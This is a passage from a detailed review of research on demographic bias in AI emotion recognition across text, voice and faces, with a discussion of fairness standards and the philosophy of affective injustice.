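If a Black man writes in AAE, the system might both overlook his sadness and report anger he doesn't feel. Neither study can confirm this, because Dorn and colleagues did not compare writers by gender and Smirnov and colleagues did not compare them by race.

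### Emotion in the voice

If the employee leaves the complaint as a voicemail, the pitch, pace and loudness help convey the emotion. But the voice also reveals a lot about who is speaking.

Synthetic voices make a swap test possible again, because researchers can change the speaker while keeping the words and tone the same. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) used a Google speech generator to read 120 emotionally neutral sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful, sad, angry and bored. They tested two commercial voice models on four of the styles. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognised the style in 71.4% of clips with female voices and 65.2% of clips with male voices. The figures for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live were 73.0% and 67.9%.

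The generator may have made the styles more distinct in its female voices. Any such difference would affect both models because they received the same clips. The gap in OpenAI's model rules out only the explanation that Google's model was just good at recognising Google's voices.

Research with real speakers suggests that models also underestimate how strongly men express emotion. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) compared how five Gemini and Qwen models and human viewers rated the intensity of emotion in videos. When actors spoke set sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated men 0.138 lower than viewers did on a scale from 0 to 1, and women 0.073 lower. For speeches in the Canadian parliament, the differences were 0.061 for men and 0.030 for women. In each set of videos, four of the five models rated men too low relative to women. One Qwen model had no clear gap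 for the actors, and another had the opposite gap for the politicians.

The human viewers had already rated the female actors about 0.055 higher than the male actors for the same emotion and instructed strength. The models therefore exaggerate a true difference if the women acted with more intensity, or add to the viewers' bias if the viewers were biased.

Licht's p-values are far too small because the tests treat 120 resamples of the same data as separate observations, which also leads to effect sizes as high as 8.6. The test clips came from only about a dozen actors, so a few unusually expressive women could have produced much of the gap. The parliamentary speeches are a useful check because they come from different speakers.

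#### Women do not always have the advantage

*CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech emotion recognition was more accurate for women, but other systems do worse on women's voices. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), a recogniser's scores, based on average recall across emotions, were 45.8 for women and 50.4 for men on one test set, and 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on another. Men were overrepresented in the training data, which probably contributed to the gap.

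The direction of the bias can also depend on the emotion. In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) trained two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, on recordings of actors and estimated how much each speaker's sex and race contributed to the error for each emotion. In the table, positive numbers mean more error for men or white speakers, and negative numbers mean more error for women or speakers who are not white.

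| Emotion | Sex, HuBERT | Sex, WavLM | Race, HuBERT | Race, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 | −0.023 | −0.041 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.060 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

Both models did worse on men's happiness and fear, and on women's sadness. Ogunnubi and colleagues conclude that race had only a weak influence overall, but for anger it mattered more than sex, age or ethnicity in both models. The error score combines misses with false positives, so it doesn't show whether the models found too much or too little anger in the voices of speakers who are not white. The numbers also have no confidence intervals. The two models' similar results are weaker support than they seem because both models learned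 from the same recordings.

A system can also learn a link between gender and emotion from its training recordings. *EMO-Debias* (2025) notes that in MSP-Podcast, a widely used collection of emotional speech, anger is more common among male speakers, and sadness and fear are more common among female speakers. A system could improve its accuracy on this collection by predicting anger more often for low voices and sadness more often for high ones. It would then be more likely to mislabel sad men and angry women.

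The gender gap in emotion recognition can also vary with the language spoken. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five speech models on acted dialogue in English, Japanese and German. For OpenAI's gpt4o-mini-audio, the gap between women and men in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 4.2 points in English, 1.6 in German and 0.1 in Japanese. Adding a transcript to the audio improved the model's emotion recognition but widened the gaps to 4.4, 5.4 and 3.0 points respectively. For another model, Voxtral, the transcript reduced the average gap, so adding one does not reliably make a voice system fairer. These figures give the size of each gap but not which gender had the lower score.

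### What audio models infer from a voice

Newer audio models process speech directly and can answer open-ended questions about it, so researchers can test whether the voice alone changes how a model judges the speaker.

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, gave eight models 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, matched so that a man and a woman spoke the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms, such as "logical" or "emotional", better described the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias. Across twelve pairs of adjectives, its odds of choosing the stereotypically male one were about 1.4 times as high for men as for women. At that ratio, if it chose the male adjective for half of the women, it would choose it for about 58% of the men. The ratio combines all twelve pairs, so the bias for "emotional"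 alone could be larger or smaller.

Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, but for two of them, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, this may be because they often couldn't tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman. They identified the speaker's gender correctly only 36% and 53.5% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time. Bias could therefore increase as audio models improve. In most of the models, a voice produced more bias than a transcript with a man's or woman's name in front of it.

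The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) played recordings of the same sentences to twelve models and asked for free-form answers. It scored the difference between the answers for men and women from 0 (identical distributions) to 100 (no overlap). The average was 14.0 when the models suggested hobbies and 12.1 when they wrote the speaker a short story about an imaginary person, but only 1.9 when they assessed the speaker as a job candidate. The job-candidate task is the closest to interview scoring, where accent is also a concern.

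The highest score for any model was 46, for hobbies. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 for two groups means that their distributions overlapped by 54%, although the paper says they barely overlapped. That is still a very large difference for a change of voice, with more cooking and yoga for women and more hiking and martial arts for men.

A model may respond differently to speakers with different accents even when it can't identify those accents. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned voices with six English accents and used them to ask three models the same questions. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet people who compared the written replies without knowing the speaker's accent rated replies to Eastern European voices as significantly less helpful than replies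 to American voices. The replies were about equally polite, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a difference.

The evidence for an accent effect is weaker than for a gender effect. When another language model rated all 2,880 replies one by one, it found no significant difference between accents. Each accent also had only one male and one female voice, so the models might have responded to something else about those two speakers or to flaws in the cloned audio. Repeating the test with many speakers per accent would show whether accent itself had an effect.

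## Social status and stored user profiles

People can signal social status through a job title, such as "Regional Director" or "Night cleaner" under the employee's complaint, or by mentioning what they earn, where they studied or whether they rent their home. Writing style is a subtler cue. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, found that models adjust only slightly to the style of different social classes and imitate upper-class style best.

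A chatbot with long-term memory can also carry these facts from one conversation to the next. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests a memory with fields for preferences, personality traits and demographics. The model updates the memory after every message and keeps old entries unless the user directly contradicts them. The researchers chose this rule because real products tend to do the same. If a user mentions in March that she cleans offices at night, the record may still include this in September, when she asks about something else.

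Models have trouble ignoring irrelevant facts in a user's profile. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user whose profile mentions lively gatherings at home asks about a moody cat. The profile made words such as "reunion", which otherwise had almost no chance of appearing in the answer, much more likely. Summaries of the user seem to cause more irrelevant personalization than individual memories. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a standing profile lowered the score for avoiding such personalization by 2.05 points, while memories retrieved for each question lowered it by 0.01.

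*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) finds that explicit cues produce stronger bias than implicit ones, but warns that explicit statements of identity are rare in real conversations. A stored profile, however, can state a user's status explicitly in every conversation.

### The user's profile and Kevin's promotion

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's status affects how a model judges other people's emotions. They gave 15 models the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, a multiple-choice test that psychologists developed for people. In one question, Kevin has been in his job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The model has to choose whether he is most likely to feel pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. The correct answer is joy.

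The model received a profile of the user before the question. Fang and colleagues took 30 profiles and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. One advantaged user is a history professor at an Ivy League university who owns a Georgian townhouse. The disadvantaged version of this user teaches at three community colleges, rents a mouldy basement and sells blood plasma to pay for research materials.

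In the paper's illustration, the answer changes from joy to pride with an advantaged profile and to relief with a disadvantaged one. The profile describes the user, but the emotion being judged is that of another person, Kevin. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant information about status can affect a model's judgement. It does not show that a model misreads the user's own emotion, because the user expresses none.

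To make sure the profile was irrelevant, the researchers asked annotators whether two people with different backgrounds might reasonably give different answers. They dropped nine of the 42 questions because the answers might differ. Each of the remaining 33 is worth about three percentage points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the seven models with a significant gap between the two versions, and for two without one.

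| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap in questions, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 | −2.3 |
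| Qwen3 4B (gap not significant) | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (gap not significant) | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 0.1 |

Six models, all large, did better with advantaged profiles. Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged ones and had the largest gap in the experiment. The other eight models had no significant gap.

A status bias can be measured only by comparing the two profile versions with each other, not with the "no profile" column, because any extra text can lower a model's score. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44% and GPT-OSS's from 64% to 44%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have lost about eleven points with an advantaged profile just because the profile made the prompt longer.

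That difference amounts to less than two questions for each of the six models that favoured advantaged users. DeepSeek-R1's gap could come from two questions that it usually gets right with one version and wrong with the other. Testing 30 profiles helps show that a gap isn't due to one odd profile, but a different set of 33 questions might still give another result.

The scores on all 42 questions offer a partial check. Five of the six large models, all but Llama 3.1 405B, still did significantly better with advantaged profiles. The results for small models were less stable. Qwen2.5's gap shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer significant, while Qwen3 4B now did four points better with disadvantaged profiles. The figures for Ministral 8B also contain an error, since they show 24 correct answers on the 33 questions but only 21 on the full 42.

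#### Status or something else in the profile

The two versions of a profile differ in more than status. The Ivy League professor is a white man and the community college teacher is a Black woman, so a model might have reacted to race or gender.

Fang and colleagues also tried adding only an income or a level of education to ten profiles, and found no significant differences. Of the three models they tested this way, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS had shown no gap with the full profiles either, so only the Llama 4 Maverick result is informative. It suggests that a single line about income matters less than a full profile, though ten profiles are too few to rule out a small effect.

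Another experiment combined three categories each of age, gender, religion and race into 81 profiles. No group had the lowest accuracy across all models. Mistral Large, for example, was about six points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was about three points more accurate for Muslim users, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

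The models' written reasoning supports the idea of a leak. Two language models classified the reasoning behind wrong answers, and people settled disagreements. By this classification, DeepSeek-R1 used the profile in 71% of its wrong answers with one version and 93% with the other, while GPT-OSS, which had no gap, used it in less than 4% with either. But using the profile doesn't always favour the advantaged user. Qwen3 4B used it in roughly half of its wrong answers and had no significant gap on the 33 questions.

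The way a system supplies the profile may matter too. When Llama 4 Maverick received only the three most relevant sentences instead of the whole profile, its gap on the 42 questions fell from 6.7 points to 3.7. Fang and colleagues also had some success training two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles.

A second test measured advice. The user states a feeling of their own, such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation", and the model picks one of four reactions that experts have ranked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.102 lower for women than for men, and 0.036 lower when it reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher for women. The paper describes the outcome both as right or wrong and as a score from 1 to 4, so it is unclear how large these gaps are. The test can't show whether a model misjudges what a poorer user feels, because the user had already named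 the emotion and the test used the 81 demographic profiles, not the advantaged and disadvantaged ones.

### The same comment from a street vendor

A writer's social status can also affect how a model summarises their writing. American government agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and some use AI to process them. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on 182 real comments about environmental rules. They removed all signs of each writer's identity, then added an opening line with a new name and job and repeated the name at the end. The 16 names suggested different races and genders, and the job was either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, then summarised each version.

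Only the job made a consistent difference. Compared with summaries of the financial analyst's comment, summaries of the street vendor's were:

- about 1% less similar in meaning to the original
- about 3% more positive in tone
- 0.7 school grades easier to read

The loss of similarity appeared in all eight models. Gender had no effect, and the apparent effects of race depended on the name. For example, summaries of comments under the name Darnell Washington changed more than average, while those under the name Tamika Jefferson changed less.

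The result for tone is the most relevant to emotion and also the least certain. Tone scores were less consistent across repeated runs than the other measures, and they narrowly missed the consistency standard that Kim and colleagues had set in advance. The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. Most summaries scored near one end of the tone scale or the other, so an average shift of 3% probably means that a few switched from negative to positive, not that all became slightly milder. Kim and colleagues did not measure anger, but if a cleaner's complaint reached a manager only as a summary, such a switch could hide how upset the cleaner was.

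The job titles themselves may explain part of the other two effects. A summary that mentions a street vendor is probably less similar to a text about environmental rules than one that mentions a financial analyst. "Financial analyst" also has three more syllables than "street vendor", and the readability formula multiplies syllables per word by 11.8. In a 100-word summary that repeats the title once, this adds

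11.8 × 3/100 ≈ 0.35

school grades, or half of the reported gap. Deleting the titles before scoring the summaries would show how much of the gap remains.

Titles can't explain the worst cases, though. One model summarised a comment in detail when no author was given, but reduced the street vendor's version to "No further substantive feedback was provided". An official who read only that summary would miss both the argument and any feeling behind it.

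*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) also finds that models simplify text for people of lower status. All four models tested gave more complex explanations of maths and science problems to students with high incomes. GPT-4o-mini's explanations for Indian students differed by 0.43 school grades between income groups. Job titles are unlikely to affect this comparison, because there is little reason to mention a student's income when explaining a maths problem.

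But low status can also help. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, had four open models decide on university applications and found that they favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with the same academic record. This preference grew when the models explained their decisions, because they cited hardship as a reason to admit someone. A model could also treat a poor person's anger as more justified, so it is hard to predict from other tasks whether a status bias in judging emotion would favour richer or poorer people.

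### Do models expect anger and pride from the powerful?

People stereotypically associate anger and pride with high status, and sadness, guilt and appreciation with low status. No published study appears to have tested whether language models share this stereotype by giving them the same event and changing only the person's rank.

The nearest experiment, in *Feeling Rules in Language Models* (2026), concerns display rules. Fan, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,320 short scenarios in which someone feels an emotion in a court, hospital, school, workplace, welfare office or police encounter. Each setting has a person with authority, such as a judge or manager, and one without it, such as a defendant or frontline worker. Six models judged whether most people in that setting would find the emotion appropriate.

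The models were more accepting of anger from people with authority. Fan and colleagues report that they were less accepting of fear and sadness from them, but their regression supports this only weakly. It gives authority an overall coefficient of −0.18, where a negative number means less disapproval, and adds a further coefficient for each emotion:

| Emotion | Additional coefficient | Total for authority |
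|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| Fear | +0.24 | +0.06 |
| Sadness | +0.19 | +0.01 |

If the coefficients add in the usual way, authority makes a clear difference only for anger. The coefficients' exact size is also doubtful, because raising an emotion from the lowest to the highest of five intensities would add 4 × 0.42 = 1.68 to an outcome that runs only from 0 to 1.

Fan and colleagues don't report a separate effect of authority on judgements of pride. For a judge who shows moderate pride in public, the published variance implies that the models split four to two over whether the pride was inappropriate. A model can rate a manager's anger as appropriate without predicting that managers will be angry.

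*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* reports that when the Llama model labelled 2,700 scenarios as a high-income person and then as a low-income person, 707 labels differed, compared with 419 when it answered as a man and as a woman. The low-income persona chose happiness, hope and frustration more often, and the high-income persona chose excitement more often. This doesn't match the human stereotype, but the study varied the income of the person reading the scenario, not the person in it. Many of the differences may also be minor, since some of the 135 emotion words mean nearly the same thing.

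The *CEI* benchmark (2026) labels who has more power in each of its 300 conversations and tests whether AI systems can identify what the speaker feels. But only 22 of the conversations have a subordinate speaking to a superior, and the conversations differ in content, so a gap in results between ranks could come from what the speakers say rather than their rank.

In Fang and colleagues' experiment, pride and relief are both possible answers to the question about Kevin, but the score counts both as wrong, so it can't show whether advantaged profiles lead to more answers of "pride". Counting each answer separately would show this, but the profiles change only the user's status. To test the stereotype itself, researchers would have to change Kevin's status, for example by making him a director in one version and a porter in the other.

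## What equal treatment of emotional expression requires

A swap test can show that the anger score of the employee's complaint rises when the signature changes from Heather to Latoya. Concluding that the rise is unfair requires a further assumption, that the score should stay the same. Bias researchers often make this assumption with little argument. It is usually right, but not always, and a system can satisfy it and still treat one group much worse than another.

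### The argument for invariance

The argument for invariance, meaning that a judgement should not change with the person's identity, has three premises:

1. The same words, or the same face, are the same evidence about what someone feels.
2. A person's group is not legitimate evidence about what that person feels.
3. A judgement about someone's feelings should rest only on legitimate evidence.

If all three are true, two people who send the same message give the system the same evidence, so it should give them the same score.

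Kamruzzaman and colleagues consider a model fair if its answers stay the same when a person's race, skin tone or gender changes, except where these are "semantically relevant" to the event. They dropped two events from their sample because both mentioned race. In one, someone had seen a television report from South Africa in which a policeman attacked a group of Black people with a whip. A Black viewer might well react differently from a white one, so a model that gave different answers for the two wouldn't necessarily be biased.

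This exception could exempt almost every case from the rule, because racism might play a part in almost any event at work. Kamruzzaman and colleagues limit it to cases where the event's content supports the association. The whip attack meets this condition, but LLaVA's remark that a misunderstood Black man has to deal with injustice every day does not, because the model added the injustice itself.

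Herbert and colleagues use a weaker standard. They call a model unbiased if it gives each emotion label to men and women equally often. They present this 50:50 split as a way to measure bias, not a claim about how men and women express emotion, and defend it by saying that nobody knows the true distribution. The standard works for their captions, which come in matched pairs. It would be a bad standard for real messages, because a perfectly accurate classifier would fail it if, for example, women at a company wrote 60 angry messages and men wrote 40.

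### When the same words mean different things

The same words are not always the same evidence, as the teasing use of "You're a fool" shows. Suppose people in each of two communities send this sentence 100 times. They mean it angrily 80 times in community A and 20 times in community B. A system that sees only the sentence has to give the same answer every time:

| System's answer | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
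|---|---|---|---|
| Always "angry" | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Always "not angry" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| "Angry" for A, "not angry" for B | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Taking community into account removes more than half of the errors, so here invariance makes the system less accurate. But the more accurate system fails to detect anger in any of the 20 people in community B who really were angry.

Both communities would benefit if the system read the rest of the conversation. An hour of jokes before the sentence, or a laughing reply after it, is evidence about this particular exchange, and with that evidence, knowing who is speaking adds much less. A racial label is also a poor guide to how someone speaks. The example is therefore a good reason to let a system respond to dialect and context, but a weak reason to let it respond to race.

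*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compares people in Japan, North America and Europe, and finds that many facial movements accompany similar experiences in Japan but differ in intensity. A system that applied one intensity threshold everywhere would miss more feelings in places where people move their faces less.

### If groups really differ

The strongest objection to invariance is statistical. If one group is angry more often, then membership in that group is evidence of anger, even if it is weak evidence. Bayes' rule says how much difference it should make:

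odds of anger after reading the message = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an angry writer is than a calm one to send a given message. Suppose 20% of group A's messages and 30% of group B's are angry. The table shows the probability that a given message is angry.

| Message | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (likelihood ratio 2) | 33% | 46% |
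| Openly furious (likelihood ratio 50) | 93% | 96% |

Group membership matters a lot for the ambiguous message and hardly at all for the furious one. So a rational observer with accurate figures would show the same pattern as someone who fills gaps with a stereotype, and we can't tell them apart from the pattern alone.

The objection holds only if groups actually differ, and for anger the evidence that they do is poor. Men and women report feeling similar amounts of anger, as do Black and white Americans. Groups may differ more in how much anger they show. If women express less anger than they feel, as some studies suggest, then a mildly worded complaint from a woman is evidence of slightly more anger than the same complaint from a man. An AI system that corrected accurately for gender would then rate the woman as slightly angrier, contrary to the "angry man" stereotype.

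Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that race and gender, unlike culture or religion, do not determine a person's emotional life. Groups may still differ on average, because people who suffer more injustice may have more to be angry about, but that difference would come from what happens to them. If Black employees were angrier on average because managers ignored them more often, a system told that a manager had ignored an employee three times would count the same fact twice by also raising the employee's anger score for being Black.

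### When an accurate average wrongs someone

Suppose the figures in the table were correct and the system reported anger whenever the probability exceeded 40%. It would then report every ambiguous message from group B as angry and none from group A. Of the reported writers in group B, 54% would not be angry. They would have written exactly what calm people in group A wrote, but would come under suspicion because of how other members of their group behave. They could avoid this only by writing more carefully than everyone else.

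Doctors, however, also take age and sex into account when they interpret symptoms, and few patients feel wronged by that. The difference is that a doctor who raises the estimated risk usually orders a test for the patient's benefit, whereas an employer who raises the estimated anger may hold it against the employee. Ignoring accurate group averages is therefore easier to defend when a judgement can lead to a penalty than when it can only lead to an offer of help. Using averages in either case requires knowing them, and Herbert and colleagues are right that nobody has objective ones for emotions.

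### Equal error rates

A rival standard concerns mistakes rather than inputs. It requires a system to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group, and the correct labels must come from the speakers themselves or from readers in their community.

A simple example shows how much the two standards can differ. A company's software labels a message angry whenever it contains profanity. Groups A and B each send 1,000 messages, including 200 angry ones. Angry people swear equally often in both groups, but members of group B also swear a lot when joking among themselves.

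| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 200 | 200 |
| – with profanity | 120 | 120 |
| Messages without anger | 800 | 800 |
| – with profanity | 40 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of anger reports that are correct | 75% | 43% |

Because the rule uses only the words, it passes any test that swaps names, photographs or profiles. But its false positive rate is four times as high for group B, and most of its reports about that group are wrong.

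The company could tell the software to ignore profanity from group B unless the message contains a second sign of anger. With a suitable second sign, this might bring the false positive rate down to 5%. But the same sentence would then count as anger from one person and not from another, so the software would fail the swap test.

A better rule can avoid the conflict between invariance and equal error rates. Suppose 128 of the 160 harmless messages from group B, and 8 of the 40 from group A, use profanity in constructions that carry no hostility, such as "his ass" for "him". If the software ignores these constructions whoever uses them, 32 false reports remain in each group, a rate of 4%. It then satisfies both standards, provided that it didn't need those constructions to detect any of the angry messages. Much of the conflict comes from crude rules. It persists only where identical words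 mean different things and the system has no context to tell the meanings apart.

When two groups differ in how often their messages are angry, someone has to choose which errors to equalise. For example, a detector might have a 5% false positive rate and a 40% false negative rate in both groups. If 20% of one group's messages are angry and 10% of the other's are, 75% of the detector's reports of anger are correct in the first group and 57% in the second. As long as the groups differ in how often their messages are angry, no detector that sometimes reports anger falsely can equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of reports that are correct.

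A company could also equalise the rates by making the system worse. In the profanity example, reporting another 120 calm messages from group A at random would bring both false positive rates to 20% and help nobody. The standard also depends on accurate labels, and readers from the speaker's community know what a phrase usually means there but not what a particular speaker felt. Equal totals can also hide cases where a name changes the system's judgment, if those changes cancel out, so the swap test is a useful second check even where equal error rates are the main goal.

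### Whether faces reveal feelings at all

Both standards assume that an expression is evidence of the feeling behind it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case against this assumption for faces. It reviews research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, examining how often each emotion comes with its supposed expression, whether that expression also occurs with other states, and whether these patterns hold across cultures and situations. It concludes that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but that the link is weak, scowls often mean something else, and context matters a great deal.

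The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. At that rate, someone who is angry 10% of the time and also scowls during 5% of the remaining time, perhaps while concentrating, would scowl 25 times in anger and 45 times for other reasons in 1,000 moments. Only 36% of the scowls would express anger, and software that looks for scowls would miss three quarters of the angry moments. Yet an experiment could correctly report that scowling in anger is far above chance, because it is five times as common then as at other times.

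Barrett and colleagues also argue that a common method, asking participants to match a face to a word from a short list, exaggerates how well people read faces. Participants who can choose from only six emotions can't call a scowl "puzzled" or "determined", as people do when the task allows it. When Hadza participants in Tanzania labelled faces in their own words, 65% called a scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces. Trobriand Islanders interpreted the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners associate with fear as a threat.

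On this view, emotion software that analyses faces detects movements, not emotions. Barrett and colleagues still think facial movements carry meaning, and that combining many signals, such as posture, voice, bodily changes and the situation, might work much better, especially if a system learns how one particular person behaves. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams at the 2008 US Open, which viewers interpret differently once they learn that she had just beaten her sister.

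#### The critics' evidence

The best reply comes from research that compares people's facial expressions with what they say they feel. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* draws on 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, along with the participants' own reports. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of experience, twice as many as the six emotions in the 2019 review, although people's experiences varied enormously. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* finds that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures. This is good evidence against the idea that each culture reads faces in its own way, but it concerns what observers see in a face rather than what the person feels.

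Another large study applied machine learning to more than six million videos. In Scientific American, Barrett objects that the people who labelled the faces could use only the labels they were given. Software trained on such labels will find emotions in every face because the labellers had to choose an emotion each time.

The number of dimensions is also a poor guide to how well anyone can read a face. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, compare two studies of how the same 2,185 videos made people feel. One found 27 dimensions of emotion and the other found three. The first study kept every statistically reliable dimension, however little it explained, while the second kept only those that accounted for most of the variation. Similarly, a face may predict 12 dimensions reliably and still leave most of what a person feels unexplained.

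*Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes a system that used ordinary, infrared and thermal cameras to work out which of five kinds of video someone was watching. It was right 43.62% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is evidence that faces carry some information about emotion, but the system was still wrong more often than right. *More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found no specific facial behaviour for five of them, including admiration.

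Better AI has not ended the dispute. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports models that exceed expert agreement on fine-grained facial emotion. But a model that agrees with experts may also share their biases. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) presents Barrett's view that machine learning hasn't settled how to classify emotions. It mentions software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Nobody can check these precise-looking figures against what the sitter felt.

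Equal scores are not enough for fairness. If a scowl is poor evidence of anger, a system that rates scowling Black and white candidates as equally angry is unreliable for both groups.

#### Does the same doubt apply to text?

The findings about faces don't transfer directly to writing, because a writer can name an emotion, as in "I am furious", which is impossible with a facial expression alone. The statement may still be insincere or sarcastic.

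Many messages don't name the writer's emotion, however, and inferring it then raises the same questions as inferring emotion from a face. The employee's complaint contains no emotion word, so angry people can evidently write without using one. People can also use profanity without being angry. The higher error rates on tweets in African American English show that what a classifier has learned from one community may not hold in another.

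Lin and colleagues add that people who label a short account of an event may report either what it makes them feel or what they think someone is supposed to feel in that situation. If annotators do the latter, a classifier trained on their answers will learn a shared idea of anger, including any stereotypes in it. Conclusions about emotion can also depend on the measure used. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026), Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes a study of 351,734 narratives in which some conclusions did not hold when the measure changed.

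It is therefore reasonable to trust software that finds stated anger in a text more than software said to find hidden anger in a text or a face.

### When justified anger counts against people

Even if a system ignored identity, made equally few errors for every group and read feelings perfectly, the employee might still suffer for being angry. The philosopher Srinivasan (2018) explains in *The Aptness of Anger* why this can be an injustice.

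Srinivasan begins with a debate at the Cambridge Union in 1965. James Baldwin described what Black Americans had suffered, and William F. Buckley replied, in effect, that their anger would only hurt them. Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger often makes things worse for victims of injustice, but argues that it can still be apt, meaning that it fits what happened. Anger is apt only if someone has committed a real moral wrong and the angry person knows about it. The anger must also respond to that wrong and be proportionate to it. The employee's anger could meet these conditions if the manager owed the earlier reports an answer and ignored them.

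Victims of injustice may have to choose between justified anger and their own interests. Srinivasan calls this affective injustice and describes it as a "psychic tax" on top of the original wrong. Emotion software can add to this burden. If a company forwards messages with high anger scores to the personnel department, a neglected employee has to choose between expressing justified anger and avoiding a report. If the software gives Black employees higher scores for the same anger, they are more likely to be reported for expressing it.

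Srinivasan also points out that people often dismiss anger by giving a cause for it instead of a reason. They say that a woman is angry because she is shrill, not because of what someone did to her. Brescoll and Uhlmann's evaluators similarly attributed women's anger to their character. Even an accurate anger score can have this effect, because "Anger: 0.8" describes the employee's state but leaves out the three ignored reports.

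Srinivasan compares affective injustice with what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, which includes treating someone as an unreliable witness because of a prejudiced stereotype. The two harms can occur together. A manager who sees a high anger score may doubt that the employee raised the problem three times. But even a manager who believes the employee may treat the anger as a defect of temperament, which is a separate harm.

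Kamruzzaman and colleagues use the idea more broadly, arguing that emotion stereotypes are a foundation of affective injustice because they make a group's feelings seem illegitimate. Under Srinivasan's definition, software mislabeling a friendly joke as angry isn't by itself affective injustice, because there is no justified anger to hold back. But such errors can contribute to the injustice by strengthening a group's reputation for anger, which makes its justified complaints easier to dismiss.

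#### Objections to defending anger

Srinivasan's main opponents are the philosophers Martha Nussbaum, who argues that anger involves a wish for revenge, and Glen Pettigrove, who argues that it clouds judgement. Srinivasan replies that angry people often want the wrongdoer to recognise the harm rather than simply to suffer, and that anger can also help people understand an injustice. *Reframing Affective Injustice* accepts that anger may be permissible and even useful, but doubts that it can be apt, because it can serve a good cause and still lead people astray.

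Bertram (2019) finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but notes in *Haters gonna hate* that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. This is a serious obstacle for software, because a classifier given an angry complaint that a manager ignored three reports can't tell whether that happened, let alone whether it was wrong. The sensible response is to stop drawing conclusions about people from their anger alone, rather than try to build software that detects apt anger, and to make sure that whoever sees the score also sees the reason for the anger.

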